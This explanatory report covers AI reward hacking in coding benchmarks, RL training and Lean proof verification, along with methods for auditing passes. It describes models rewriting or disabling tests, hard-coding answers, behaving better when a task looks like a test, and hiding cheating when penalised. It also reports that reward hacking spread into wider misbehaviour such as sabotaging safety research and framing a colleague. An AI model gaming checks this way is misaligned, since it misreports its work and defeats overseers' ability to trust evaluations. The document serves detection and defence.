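| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

All six rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test with only 40 attempts. If so, the gap between 45% and 37.5% is three attempts and could easily be chance. The drop from 45% to 12.5% would be 13, so the newer model seems to follow the instruction better. Instructions don't always help. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6's rate rose from 24.0% to 31.6% with the same kind of instruction, while Mythos Preview's fell from 13.3% to 3.8%.

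By September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the model as less likely than its predecessors to claim falsely that it had completed a task. The newest rates come from peralice's unfinished benchmark of honeypots, tasks with a deliberately tempting shortcut. Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time on average and Opus 5.5 about 30%. Peralice spent a couple of days on this work and calls it very tentative. Its tasks and scoring also differ from ImpossibleBench's, so the 10% can't be compared with GPT-5's 76% to measure progress.

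The low figure may also understate cheating in ordinary work, if models cheat less when a task looks like a test. On one honeypot, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. One honeypot is thin evidence, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large.

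### When the tests themselves are faulty

A faulty test can accept incorrect code, which causes false passes, or reject correct code, which lowers scores. Audits of SWE-bench have mostly found tests that reject correct code, partly because of where the auditors looked.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems that software engineers had already screened. Each has tests that should start passing once the bug is fixed, and others that should keep passing. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

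In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require details that are not in the description. One test for the code checker Pylint imports a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails before the test starts. In another 18.8%, the tests check for functionality beyond what the description covers. A problem from the mathematics library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

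If nobody could honestly pass those 82 problems, the highest honest score would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. The ceiling is approximate, because some of the 82 are extremely difficult rather than impossible, but it suggests that little room for real improvement remained.

Models can also pass faulty tests of this kind from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem description does not specify. The model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks. Remembered code may fully fix the bug, but the pass is still false as a measurement of skill.

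OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor but later withdrew the recommendation. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review led by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of them broken, and human engineers found 249. Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

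Here the audit did count tests that accept wrong code. The agents' review found tests that miss part of the requested feature in 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks, or about 30. Human reviewers chose this as the main fault in 9.4%, or about 69. The true number could be higher, because a filter is unlikely to flag a task when an incomplete fix passes every test.

Scores on the benchmark had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A model at 80.3% passes 587 tasks, but only 531 tasks were unbroken by the first review's count, and 482 by the second's. At least 56 of the model's passes by the first count, or 105 by the second, therefore came from broken tasks. Some of these will be incomplete fixes and others correct code that happened to satisfy an overly strict test, but the score alone doesn't show which are which.

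### How to check a program that passed

1. Keep some tests hidden, and score the program on those. A large gap between the visible and hidden scores is a sign of special-casing. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* used such a gap to study agents that repeatedly optimise code, by scoring the results on tasks that the agents could not access. The task description has to state every name and format that the hidden tests rely on, or they will reject correct programs as the Pylint test did.

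2. Generate new random inputs for each scoring run, and add boundary cases by hand. The expected outputs can come from a slow but trusted program. Where none exists, test a property instead. A sorted list, for example, must be in order and contain the same items as the original.

3. Make the visible tests read-only, and restore them from a clean copy before scoring. Remove later versions of the project from its history too. A changed test file is worth keeping as evidence even when the restored tests fail the program.

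4. Run the scoring in a separate process that the submission cannot reach. Send the inputs as plain data, read the outputs as plain data, and time the run from outside. An object that claims to equal everything then arrives as an ordinary value. An early exit leaves outputs missing, which should count as failures whatever the exit code was. This separation does nothing against special-casing, so hidden tests remain necessary.

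5. Plant some impossible tasks among the ordinary ones. Flip one expected value in an existing test, and confirm that the known solution now fails. If a model cheats on 30% of such tasks, nine of them give a better than 95% chance of catching it at least once. At 10%, it takes 29. The planted tasks should look like the rest, in case the model behaves better when it recognises a test. A developer who also uses them in training must not reward a pass.

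6. Read a random sample of the passes, comparing the code with the specification and with the model's own account of it. peralice first took the alarms about Fable 5.2 for a bug in the grader, because the model's explanations sounded honest. The code contained slightly different numbers from the ones it described, and the difference mattered. Language models can help to choose what to read. In tests by Zhong and colleagues, two Claude models caught 86% to 89% of false passes on the short contest problems but only 42% to 65% on the SWE-bench tasks, so the sample should include passes that raised no alarm.

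## Training a model against a flawed checker

A false pass on a benchmark makes one score wrong, but in training it also makes the model more likely to repeat the behaviour that produced it. A model that at first exploits a flaw in the checker once in a thousand attempts can learn to do so routinely.

### How a rare exploit takes over

Suppose a model has two strategies for a set of hard problems. In 99.9% of attempts it tries to solve the problem honestly, and 1% of these attempts pass. In the other 0.1% it uses an exploit that passes 90% of the time. An idealised training round multiplies each strategy's share by its pass rate, then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. After one round, the exploit's share is

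0.001 × 0.9 / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8%.

| Rounds of training | Attempts using the exploit | Attempts that pass | Attempts that solve the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.4% | 0.9% |
| 2 | 89.0% | 80.2% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 89.9% | 0.001% |

Someone who saw only the pass rate would think the model had learned to solve the problems.

The ratio of exploits to honest attempts grows by a factor of 0.9/0.01 = 90 in each round. On easier problems, where 60% of honest attempts pass, the factor is only 1.5, and the exploit takes about 17 rounds to make up half of all attempts. If more than 90% of honest attempts pass, the exploit gradually disappears. A flawed checker therefore does the most damage on problems that the model can't yet solve. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's false passes were likewise most common on hard competition problems.

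The exploit has to turn up before training can reinforce it. If each attempt hits the flaw with probability q, the chance that k attempts include at least one hit is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

In the example, q starts at 0.0009. A training step with 256 attempts has a 21% chance of hitting the flaw at least once, and ten such steps have a 90% chance. Even if the chance of hitting a flaw is one in a million per attempt, a million attempts have a 63% chance of hitting it at least once.

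This model is close to how a common training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), works. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under simplifying assumptions, GRPO follows the equation biologists use for natural selection, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average.

Their main result assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. Under that assumption, if the checker accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones, training eliminates wrong answers, and the checker's errors only slow this down. In the example above, the checker initially accepts fewer than one wrong attempt in a thousand, but the model still ends up relying on the exploit because it can repeat the exploit on any problem, while it has to find each correct solution separately.

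### What real training adds

The idealised model keeps both pass rates fixed. In real training, honest attempts also improve, and if they improve quickly enough, they can prevent an exploit from taking over. Each update is also much smaller than multiplying by the pass rate, so exploits take anywhere from about ten to several hundred steps to take over.

Training cannot reinforce a strategy that the model never tries, however much reward it would earn. Rad and colleagues make this point about correct solutions, and it applies equally to exploits. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers planted eight biases in model judges. Training led to exploitation of six of them, after 68 to 478 steps, but never of the other two. An exploit that has become rare can also return. In another study in their survey, a model's early attempts to overwrite the checker failed and became rarer,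 but later attempts succeeded, most readily when reward from honest solutions was scarce.

The exploit also has to earn more reward than honest attempts. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reports arithmetic experiments in which the word "python" could make the checker accept a wrong answer. When the flaw worked every time, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. When it worked 80% of the time, it delayed training considerably but no longer caused a full collapse. When it worked 50% of the time, the model didn't exploit it. The selection model predicts this, provided that honest attempts soon passed more than half the time.

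Mixing in tasks where an exploit fails can also keep a model from learning it. If the exploit passes 90% of the time on a tenth of the tasks and never on the rest, a model that can't tell which tasks are vulnerable would pass only 9% of the time by using it, so training favours honest attempts that pass 30% of the time. A model that can recognise the vulnerable tasks can still learn to use the exploit on those alone.

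A penalty directly lowers the exploit's reward. If a detector catches a fraction d of the exploit's uses and cancels their reward, the exploit's average reward is 0.9(1 − d). To stop the exploit from becoming more common, the detector must catch about 99% of uses if honest attempts pass 1% of the time, but only 45% if they pass half the time.

### Listing cases instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies puzzles about trains. The model gets a description of each train's cars and the train's direction, east or west. It has to write a logical rule that explains the directions, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The usual checker applies the rule to the same trains and compares the directions, so a submission that just lists the answers ("train 0 goes east, train 1 goes west") passes.

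Their test for telling a real rule from a list renames every train and car, leaves colours and other properties alone, and checks the same submission again. A real rule still works because it doesn't mention any train by name, but a list fails because train 0 no longer exists. The test needs only the model's answer, so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

They gave each model 1,000 puzzles and counted the answers that passed the usual checker but failed after renaming:

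| Model | Shortcuts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 |
| Olmo-3.1 32B | 13 |
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| Olmo-3 7B and 32B | 0 |
| Eight models without training on checkable rewards | 0 |

More than 90% of the shortcuts were on the harder half of the puzzles. Some were plain lists, but GPT-5 also produced one that looked like a rule, with the names of individual cars hidden in its conditions.

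Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained on checkable rewards. The table supports this less well than they suggest. Two of the trained Olmo models took no shortcuts, and neither did GPT-5 mini at low effort, though it took 83 at high effort. Helff and colleagues also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models.

Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with the usual checker and one with a checker that renames the trains. With the usual checker, the reward and the score under renaming rose together until about step 250. The reward then kept climbing while the score under renaming levelled off, and by step 500 they were about 3.5 points apart, on a scale where the maximum reward was 10. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. This shows that the choice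 of checker can cause the habit, though only for one type of puzzle, one small model and one run with each checker.

### Habits that start in the training data

Before reinforcement learning, developers often fine-tune a model on solutions written by a stronger one. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model can learn to cheat at this stage. The task is an arithmetic game where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model receives one file with the problem and another with the test, and can edit both. The researchers planted this flaw so that they could calculate exactly which passes were false.

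OpenAI's o4-mini was asked for about 16,000 example solutions, and the 15,599 that passed the test were kept. About 1.2% of these were cheats, although o4-mini hadn't been asked to cheat. When it couldn't solve a problem, it sometimes rewrote the test or made the test always return "true".

Two of eight models learned to cheat when they went straight into reinforcement learning. The researchers fine-tuned the other six on o4-mini's examples before reinforcement learning. Of these, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B cheated in 80–90% of attempts at their peak, and their real success rate collapsed, while Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated. Contaminating about 1% of the data was therefore enough to lead some of these models to cheat, but not most.

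The examples also influenced how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen them, overwrote the test. Qwen2.5-3B, which had found its own exploit, changed the target number to one it could reach. Cheating also increased on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that had copied expected answers from those tests rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% for a coding model. A language model judged which solutions had copied answers, and it agreed only moderately to substantially with human graders.

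IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four more environments with planted loopholes. In the first, a model grades its own answers and is audited only occasionally. In the second, it submits code along with a score field it can edit. The third rewards word overlap in summaries, and the fourth lets a model behave safely only when the style of a prompt suggests a test. Models learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to, and fine-tuning a second model on a cheating model's output made the second one cheat more. The article gives no rates, so it doesn't show how easily the cheating spreads.

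### A flawed test suite that did little harm

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied flaws that nobody had planted. MBPP, a widely used set of short programming tasks, has about three tests per task, and wrong programs often pass them. An extended version has about 105 per task. Zhang trained two copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks, rewarding one for passing the original tests and the other for passing the extended tests, and repeated the comparison with five random seeds.

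After 400 training steps, the original tests had given 8.37 percentage points more reward than the stricter ones. But on unseen tasks, the version trained with the stricter tests scored only 0.20 points higher, and a gap above 0.75 points was unlikely given the data. False passes did not become more common during training. Results were similar for two other small models.

Only some of the extra reward went to bad code. Zhang examined all 2,821 false passes in the main experiment and found that about 48% were definitely wrong programs. Most of the others failed the extended tests because of faults in those tests or disagreements over conventions.

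The selection model explains why no trick for passing the tests took over. A wrong program that passes three weak tests is usually an honest attempt at that particular task, so it gives the model no trick to repeat on other tasks. Correct programs for the same task also get the same reward. In the largest group of definitely wrong programs, all 55 were different. The untrained models already made the same mistakes, so training with weak tests mostly left existing errors in place rather than adding new ones. The experiment can't rule out that false passes would become more common in larger models or longer runs.

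### Does cheating on tests lead to wider misbehaviour?

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that Claude models that learned to cheat on coding tasks also misbehaved elsewhere. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models sabotaged safety research, reasoned about harmful goals, and pretended to share their developers' aims. The tasks came from Anthropic's real training environments, but the researchers helped the models find the exploits by describing them in the prompt or in invented documents added to the training data.

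Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment at the UK AI Security Institute with four open models. When the prompt described the exploits and asked the models not to use them, all four learned to use them in most settings. Wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the most affected of these runs, it averaged 4% to 6% across the tests. When the models learned about the exploits from documents instead, the average reached 13% in one run, mostly because of a single scenario in which a trading assistant can frame a human colleague for misconduct to expand its role. The model did so in 65% of trials. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest model, showed little increase in misbehaviour in the prompted setting and didn't learn to cheat from documents alone.

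Jose and Stastny found a clearer effect with Llama 3.3 70B. They trained it on 103 contest problems with deliberately wrong tests and gave it hints about the available exploits. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it scored clearly worse on misalignment tests than in runs where it did not.

Later work confirms that the effect can occur outside Anthropic, but it varies widely with the model and the set-up. The tests are staged scenarios scored by a language model. In both follow-up studies, the models were told about the exploits, so it is less clear what happens when a model finds a flaw by itself.

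### Which results apply to ordinary training

| Study | Where the flaw came from | How models came to exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| Helff and colleagues | A weakness of the usual checker for such puzzles | Unaided |
| *Gaia2* | A mistake in the benchmark's own checker | Unaided |
| Zhang | Too few tests in a widely used task set | Ordinary errors passed, and their share didn't grow |
| Khalifa and colleagues | Planted | Two models unaided, others after seeing examples |
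| *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* | Planted | Unaided |
| IBM Research | Planted | Unaided |
| Golechha and colleagues, Jose and Stastny | Planted | With hints or documents |

Experiments with planted flaws show what can happen when a model can reach a repeatable exploit, but not how often ordinary checkers contain one. In the unplanted cases, models found real flaws during training, as Meituan's Lean prover also did. But developers are more likely to write about a run in which something went wrong, so we can't estimate a rate from these cases either.

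Another limit is the heavy use of Qwen models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family, and Khalifa and colleagues found Qwen models much more prone to cheating than a Llama model of similar size. An exploit that comes to dominate a Qwen model's outputs during training may not do so in other models.

### What the remedies achieved

| Remedy | Measured effect | Cost or limit |
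|---|---|---|
| Renaming the trains in the checker (Helff and colleagues) | Gap of 3.5 points fell to about zero | Specific to this shortcut |
| Retraining a judge on known tricks (in Gupta and Joshi) | False passes fell from 655 to 42 per run on average, with no collapses | New tricks still worked |
| Penalising edited files (Khalifa and colleagues) | Cheating below 20%, and real success kept rising | Needs a reliable detector |
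| Removing cheats from the fine-tuning data (Khalifa and colleagues) | Cheating near zero, 78% of problems solved | Someone has to check every example once |
| Forbidding cheating in the prompt (Khalifa and colleagues) | Cheating below 20% | Real success fell to about 40%, or to zero with stricter wording |
| Permitting exploits in the training prompt (Jose and Stastny) | Wider misbehaviour similar to models that never cheated | The model still learns the exploit |

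Repairing the checker is best where possible, because the exploit then no longer earns reward. Developers can look for flaws before training starts. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, Ray (2026) fed deliberately wrong answers to simple checkers. A checker that took the first number in a response as the answer accepted 83% of them. Requiring a marked final answer reduced this to 23%, and comparing numbers exactly reduced it to zero. An automated search of a fixed pool of responses needed at most four tries to fool the faulty mathematics and tool-call checkers. These were toy checkers, so the percentages are weak evidence about checkers in real use.

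Ray warns that a stricter checker may reject correct answers in unfamiliar formats. Replacing an existing mathematics checker with a stricter one reduced accepted responses from 50 to 40 out of 100. The ten lost passes were all false, and the stricter checker still accepted all 40 correct answers. However, it failed to read more responses than the original checker did, so it could reject correct answers in a more varied set.

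A second checker that plays no part in the reward can reveal whether training is going wrong. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that training records alone cannot reveal this, even if they include every response, reward and internal update. A genuine pass and a false one earn the same reward, so the records would be the same whichever passes were genuine. Detecting false passes therefore requires a separate source of information about correctness, such as another program or a person who reads the answers.

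*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a flawed checker's score can diverge from an exact checker's. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why an access policy had allowed or blocked a request. The flawed checker rewarded explanations that cited enough reasons to determine the decision, even if some of those reasons were irrelevant. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features where three were enough. By the end of training, the flawed checker scored it at 0.940, while an exact checker not used in training scored it at 0.667, down from 0.731 at the start. Training on the exact checker instead raised the exact checker's score to 0.871 on average. Training on the flawed checker did some harm in all ten replication runs, but the amount varied widely and was clearly above chance in only seven.

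An exact checker was feasible because the policy has only 124,416 inputs. Most tasks have no such checker, so developers have to settle for a better judge or a sample that experts grade. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training against a weak and a strong model judge, with a separate panel of models as the reference. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of newly credited points that were wrong rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge on medical questions. The strong judge showed no such rise, but it could not make up for bad scoring rules, and other judges that did not use those rules still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78% of prompts.

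Using the trusted checker as an occasional reward helps only to a limited extent. In the arithmetic experiments with planted trigger words, using it on every tenth step helped with the milder flaws, but preventing a collapse required using it on every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the trigger.

Removing flawed tasks takes fewer resources. Zhang drew 16 answers per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These counts predicted well where false passes would occur in training (rank correlation 0.80). Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of the false passes. At this scale, though, the main benefit would be a more accurate training score, since the flawed tests had hardly reduced the model's real ability.

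Changing the instructions can reduce cheating or keep it from leading to wider misbehaviour. Khalifa and colleagues reduced cheating by forbidding it in the prompt, but this badly damaged the model's real performance. If the training prompt instead says that exploiting the tests is acceptable, a model that does so isn't learning to disobey. Jose and Stastny found that this permission prevented wider misbehaviour, though they note that Golechha and colleagues saw no measurable benefit on their models. Jose and Stastny then tried to teach the same permission in advance with about 56,000 invented documents. The model's answers expressed approval of the exploits, but after training it misbehaved more than models trained without the documents.

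Developers can combine several remedies. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes using a separate grading environment, cleaned project histories, and a model judge to examine the code that passed. Any hack the judge found earned no reward.

Penalizing detected exploits can also push a model toward exploits that the detector misses. Suppose two exploits each pass 90% of the time, and a detector catches 95% of the uses of one but only 20% of the uses of the other. If detected uses get no reward, the exploits' average rewards are 0.045 and 0.72, so each round of training multiplies the ratio of the subtler exploit to the obvious one by 16. Detected cheating then falls, but total cheating may not. Khalifa and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model under this kind of pressure continued to cheat but hid its intentions. Penalties worked in their own experiment, but it didn't test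 this risk, because every exploit in their game requires editing a file, which a simple comparison always detects. When a detector finds an exploit in a real run, it is safer to repair the checker and restart from a copy of the model saved before the exploit spread. Developers should also keep at least one detector out of the reward, so that training can't select for answers that get past it.

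## Auditing a pass and keeping records that others can recheck

When someone finds a flaw in a checker, everyone who relied on it has to work out which earlier passes to recheck. An audit trail makes this possible by recording what people checked and which tools they used.

Suppose an entry reads "comparator on Lean 4.31.0, nanoda off". A reader can use the release notes for version 4.33.0 in the Lean Language Reference to rule out Hulin's bug for this proof, but not the bug behind the false Collatz disproof. If the entry were only "verified in Lean", the reader would have to assume that every bug applied.

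A soundness bug in Lean could also affect security certificates. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, points out that the strictest level of Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products, requires a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification. A certificate that relied on a Lean proof would be in doubt until someone rechecked the proof with a repaired kernel. Brossard names no such product, but tells organisations that use Lean for security-critical work to recheck their existing proofs.

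### What to keep

| Record | What it lets someone do later |
|---|---|
| The question in words, the formal statement and every definition behind it | See whether a newly found translation error affects the result |
| Versions of Lean, its libraries, the harness and each kernel | Compare the pass with lists of known bugs |
| The theorem's axioms | Find the results that relied on compiled code, if the compiler turns out to be faulty |
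| The exported proof | Recheck it with newer kernels without rebuilding the project |
| Each kernel's verdict, including refusals and crashes | Distinguish "two kernels accepted it" from "one accepted it and one gave up" |
| Tests, answer keys and scoring code | Rescore saved answers after a correction |
| The number of attempts, including failures | Estimate how likely the pass is to be false |
| Prompts, tool logs and the model's visible reasoning | Tell an accident from a search for flaws |

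Comparator's settings file records part of what others need to recheck a pass. The example on Reservoir, Lean's package registry, lists the challenge, the solution, the theorems and the permitted axioms, and shows whether nanoda is on. It contains no version numbers, so these need recording separately.

An online checking service's results can also change between versions. Axiom Math describes a change to its proof-checking service, which lets a user list lemmas that a submission may leave unproved. The service used to reject a submission if the proof of a listed lemma contained an error or a forbidden axiom. It now skips those proofs, which is faster, but a file that failed under the old version can pass under the new one.

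The number of attempts shows roughly how often the system passes. When passes are rarer, a given flaw in the checker can account for a larger share of them, so publishing one success and omitting 9,999 failures hides how likely that success is to be false.

### Buzzard's four questions

In the November 2026 post on Xena, Buzzard sets out four questions to ask about a Lean repository, particularly an AI-generated one, before believing that it proves a theorem. As a procedure, they could look like this:

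| Question | What to do | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | Read the statement and its definitions | Who read them, and which numbered theorem they match |
| Does the code compile? | Build a clean copy in a sandbox | The exact copy, Lean version, hardware and build log |
| Does the code prove the theorem as stated? | Run comparator against a statement you control, and print the axioms | The settings file and the axioms |
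| Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel? | Recheck the export with other kernels | Each kernel's version and verdict |

Even compiling a proof can be hard. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his machine quickly ran out of memory. He told the company he couldn't make any claims until he had seen the code compile, and it lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory. He also notes that, for many of OpenAI's results, nobody has yet answered all four questions, though he has no reason to expect the tests to fail.

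Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies the questions to 26 small Lean files behind the pages of an AI-written website. The final versions of the files passed all six kernel checks in `lake check --paranoid`. But thirteen statements on the site had gone beyond what the files prove, and two of the original files no longer compiled under Lean 4.36.0. Only one of the 25 sets of instructions for rerunning the proofs had specified a Lean version.

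The new version also made eight theorems depend on the axiom of choice, although the pages stated that they didn't. Nobody had edited the theorems, but Lean searches its library for certain routine facts, and the new version found a different proof of one of them, which used choice. The theorems still hold, since choice is one of Lean's three standard axioms, but an axiom report should state the Lean version used. Artificial Wasteland also found that `lake check` prints the axioms used by everything it exports, including Lean's basic library. It lists all three even for a project whose only theorem uses none, so a claim about one theorem still requires `#print axioms`.

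### Standards for open problems and for benchmarks

The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* page asks for five things from anyone who claims a proof:

1. The code is in a proper project, which fixes the versions of Lean and its libraries. A loose file may compile on one computer and not on another.
2. The project builds without errors.
3. The build includes the file with the main theorem.
4. The theorem uses only the standard axioms.
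5. The theorem says what its author claims. Mathlib's maintainers have checked its statements of some famous conjectures, such as the Riemann hypothesis. For anything else, a Lean expert has to confirm the statement.

*Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, December 2025) argued that the community still needed clear guidance, a thoroughly tested comparator, and agreed challenge files for open problems that import only Mathlib. With an agreed file, the claimant and the sceptic at least argue about the same statement. Rute called comparator a beta at best, but the Lean Language Reference now recommends it for all unreviewed AI-generated proofs. The challenge files were less far along. Google DeepMind's Formal Conjectures collection relied on over 4,000 lines of supporting code that wasn't yet in Mathlib.

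Timothy Chow, another participant, recommended deciding in advance whom a check should protect against, since a government promoting a rigged cipher is a different adversary from a model that finds bugs by accident. Chow also thought that a famous conjecture is easier to check than an obscure lemma in a preprint, because an ordinary referee can't easily tell whether the Lean version of the lemma matches the original. Buzzard doubted that more documentation would help with cranks, who he said would believe their language model instead. Documentation can still help honest users. Boris Alexeev, who works on formalising Erdős problems, admitted that he had posted proofs that used `native_decide` without knowing it.

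For benchmarks, Ammanamanchi and colleagues propose release standards that are easy to adopt. They say developers should state problems with `proof_wanted`, turn `autoImplicit` off, declare no axioms, run basic checkers for arithmetic traps, name the Lean and Mathlib versions, and make sure each statement captures every part of the question. Naming the version matters because Mathlib's definitions change. When ProofNet came out, Mathlib had no definition of a perfect set, a notion from topology, so ProofNet's developers wrote out the condition themselves. A later edition uses Mathlib's new definition. The two definitions are mathematically equivalent, but a prover has to prove that before it can switch between them, so the two editions are different tests.

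Comparator's challenge files can still use `sorry` safely, because a solution that cited the unproved statement would depend on a forbidden axiom. The standards cover how developers publish problems but not how anyone publishes a score. To recheck a score, others also need the proofs, the scoring code and the number of attempts.

### A worked example: the twin prime conjecture

Suppose a company sends a mathematician 400,000 lines of AI-written Lean code and says the code proves the twin prime conjecture, which states that there are infinitely many primes p for which p + 2 is also prime. The build succeeds. The times in this example are rough guesses.

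The mathematician takes five minutes to check whether the build includes the proof. `lake build` normally compiles the project's main file and whatever that file imports. If nothing imports the file with the theorem, the build can succeed without Lean checking the proof. The mathematician also checks that the file contains a theorem and not just a definition, since defining a statement called `TwinPrimes` doesn't prove it. These checks don't establish whether the theorem is the right one.

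**Twenty minutes: is it the right statement?** Before opening the company's version, the mathematician writes a challenge file:

```
import Mathlib

theorem twin_primes : ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p : ℕ,
    N < p ∧ p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime := sorry
```

Suppose the company's version has `N < p → p.Prime ∧ (p + 2).Prime` in the second line. It differs by one symbol, but p = 0 satisfies it for every N, because no natural number is less than 0 and an implication with a false premise is true. The audit would end there. But reading this line can't reveal that another file has changed the meaning of `Prime`.

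**In an afternoon, an auditor can build the project, print its axioms and run comparator.** The build takes place in a sandbox because compiling the project runs its code. If the axioms include `sorryAx`, the proof is incomplete. If the company has assumed a known theorem as an axiom, the result is conditional on that theorem. Rute could accept this for an earlier result that is too hard to formalise, but thinks each axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. Comparator, with nanoda switched on, then compares the theorem with the mathematician's own challenge file. This exposes a redefined `Prime` and most tampering with Lean. It would miss an exploit that works against both kernels, or a mistake in the challenge file, though here that file is only three lines long.

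**Overnight**, the mathematician runs the other kernels with `lake check --paranoid`, which takes mostly machine time. This can catch a bug that the official kernel and nanoda share, but not a flaw common to all the kernels. If one kernel rejects the proof, the mathematician finds the declaration responsible and reports the disagreement to the Lean FRO, as de Moura has asked users to do.

With several days, a reviewer can look for both an exploit and the mathematical idea behind the proof. A number theorist can ask how the proof gets past the parity problem, which stops standard sieve methods from distinguishing primes from products of two primes. The reviewer can also change p + 2 to p + 1 in the theorem. The new statement is false, because one of two consecutive numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. A genuine proof would therefore fail to compile after the change. If the code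 still compiles, it is probably deriving everything from a contradiction. Failing to compile doesn't show that the proof is genuine, because an exploit that relies on the number theory could fail too.

None of these checks replaces the others. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven small Lean files that all build successfully. One is genuine, five appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and in one, 1 counts as a prime. Printing the axioms exposed two of the six fakes, and rerunning the kernel exposed another. The other three passed every automated check, including nanoda, and catching them required a person to read the definitions.

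How long to keep checking depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If a false announcement would waste 200 hours of other people's time, a two-hour check is worth doing as long as it has more than a 1% chance of finding a flaw. After six kernels have accepted a proof, a seventh with a similar design probably has less than that chance, but a second person reading the definitions may have more. For a minor lemma with a short statement, it is reasonable to stop after running comparator with two up-to-date kernels. For a proof of the twin prime conjecture, it makes sense to continue until a number theorist can explain the main idea.

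### How auditors look for a hidden exploit

Auditors need methods that cover every declaration, because reading a sample of the code is almost useless for finding an exploit. If the exploit is in one declaration out of 50,000, an auditor who reads 500 at random has a 1% chance of seeing it.

Auditors can begin by searching for metaprograms. Code has to call particular functions to send declarations directly to Lean's kernel, replace its parser or switch off checks, and a text search finds most of these calls. Some legitimate projects use the same functions to define notation, so each match needs an explanation.

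Next, auditors can load the exported declarations into a fresh Lean process, where none of the submitter's code runs, and write each one out as ordinary source. Re-elaborating that source repeats checks that a metaprogram may have bypassed, as one did in the Collatz case. A short program can do this for the whole project and list the failures, so auditors know where to look.

Other AI models can review far more code than a person can. Removing the comments first is sensible, since they may contain a persuasive but false explanation, and so is using models from more than one developer. The auditor can also measure how often a model finds exploits by hiding an old, patched one in a copy of the project. If the model finds it in only two out of ten trials, then finding nothing in the real submission is weak evidence that the submission is clean.

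### The wager

In September 2026 two formal-methods practitioners bet $256 on whether an AI-written proof would get past this kind of scrutiny. The one who bets that it will wins if all of the following happen within a year of their announcement:

- Someone posts or publishes an AI-generated Lean proof that passes comparator.
- People discuss it, for example on the Lean forum because it claims a significant result, and at least two experienced Lean programmers spend some time examining it.
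- Despite this attention, it takes at least 48 hours to discover that the proof is flawed, either because the statement is subtly wrong or because the proof exploits a subtle bug in Lean, in a broad sense.

The loser pays a charity of the winner's choice.

The bettor on the yes side expects AI companies to train heavily on Lean because it gives an automatic reward, and thinks such training consistently produces models that cheat. As models improve, their exploits should become harder to spot.

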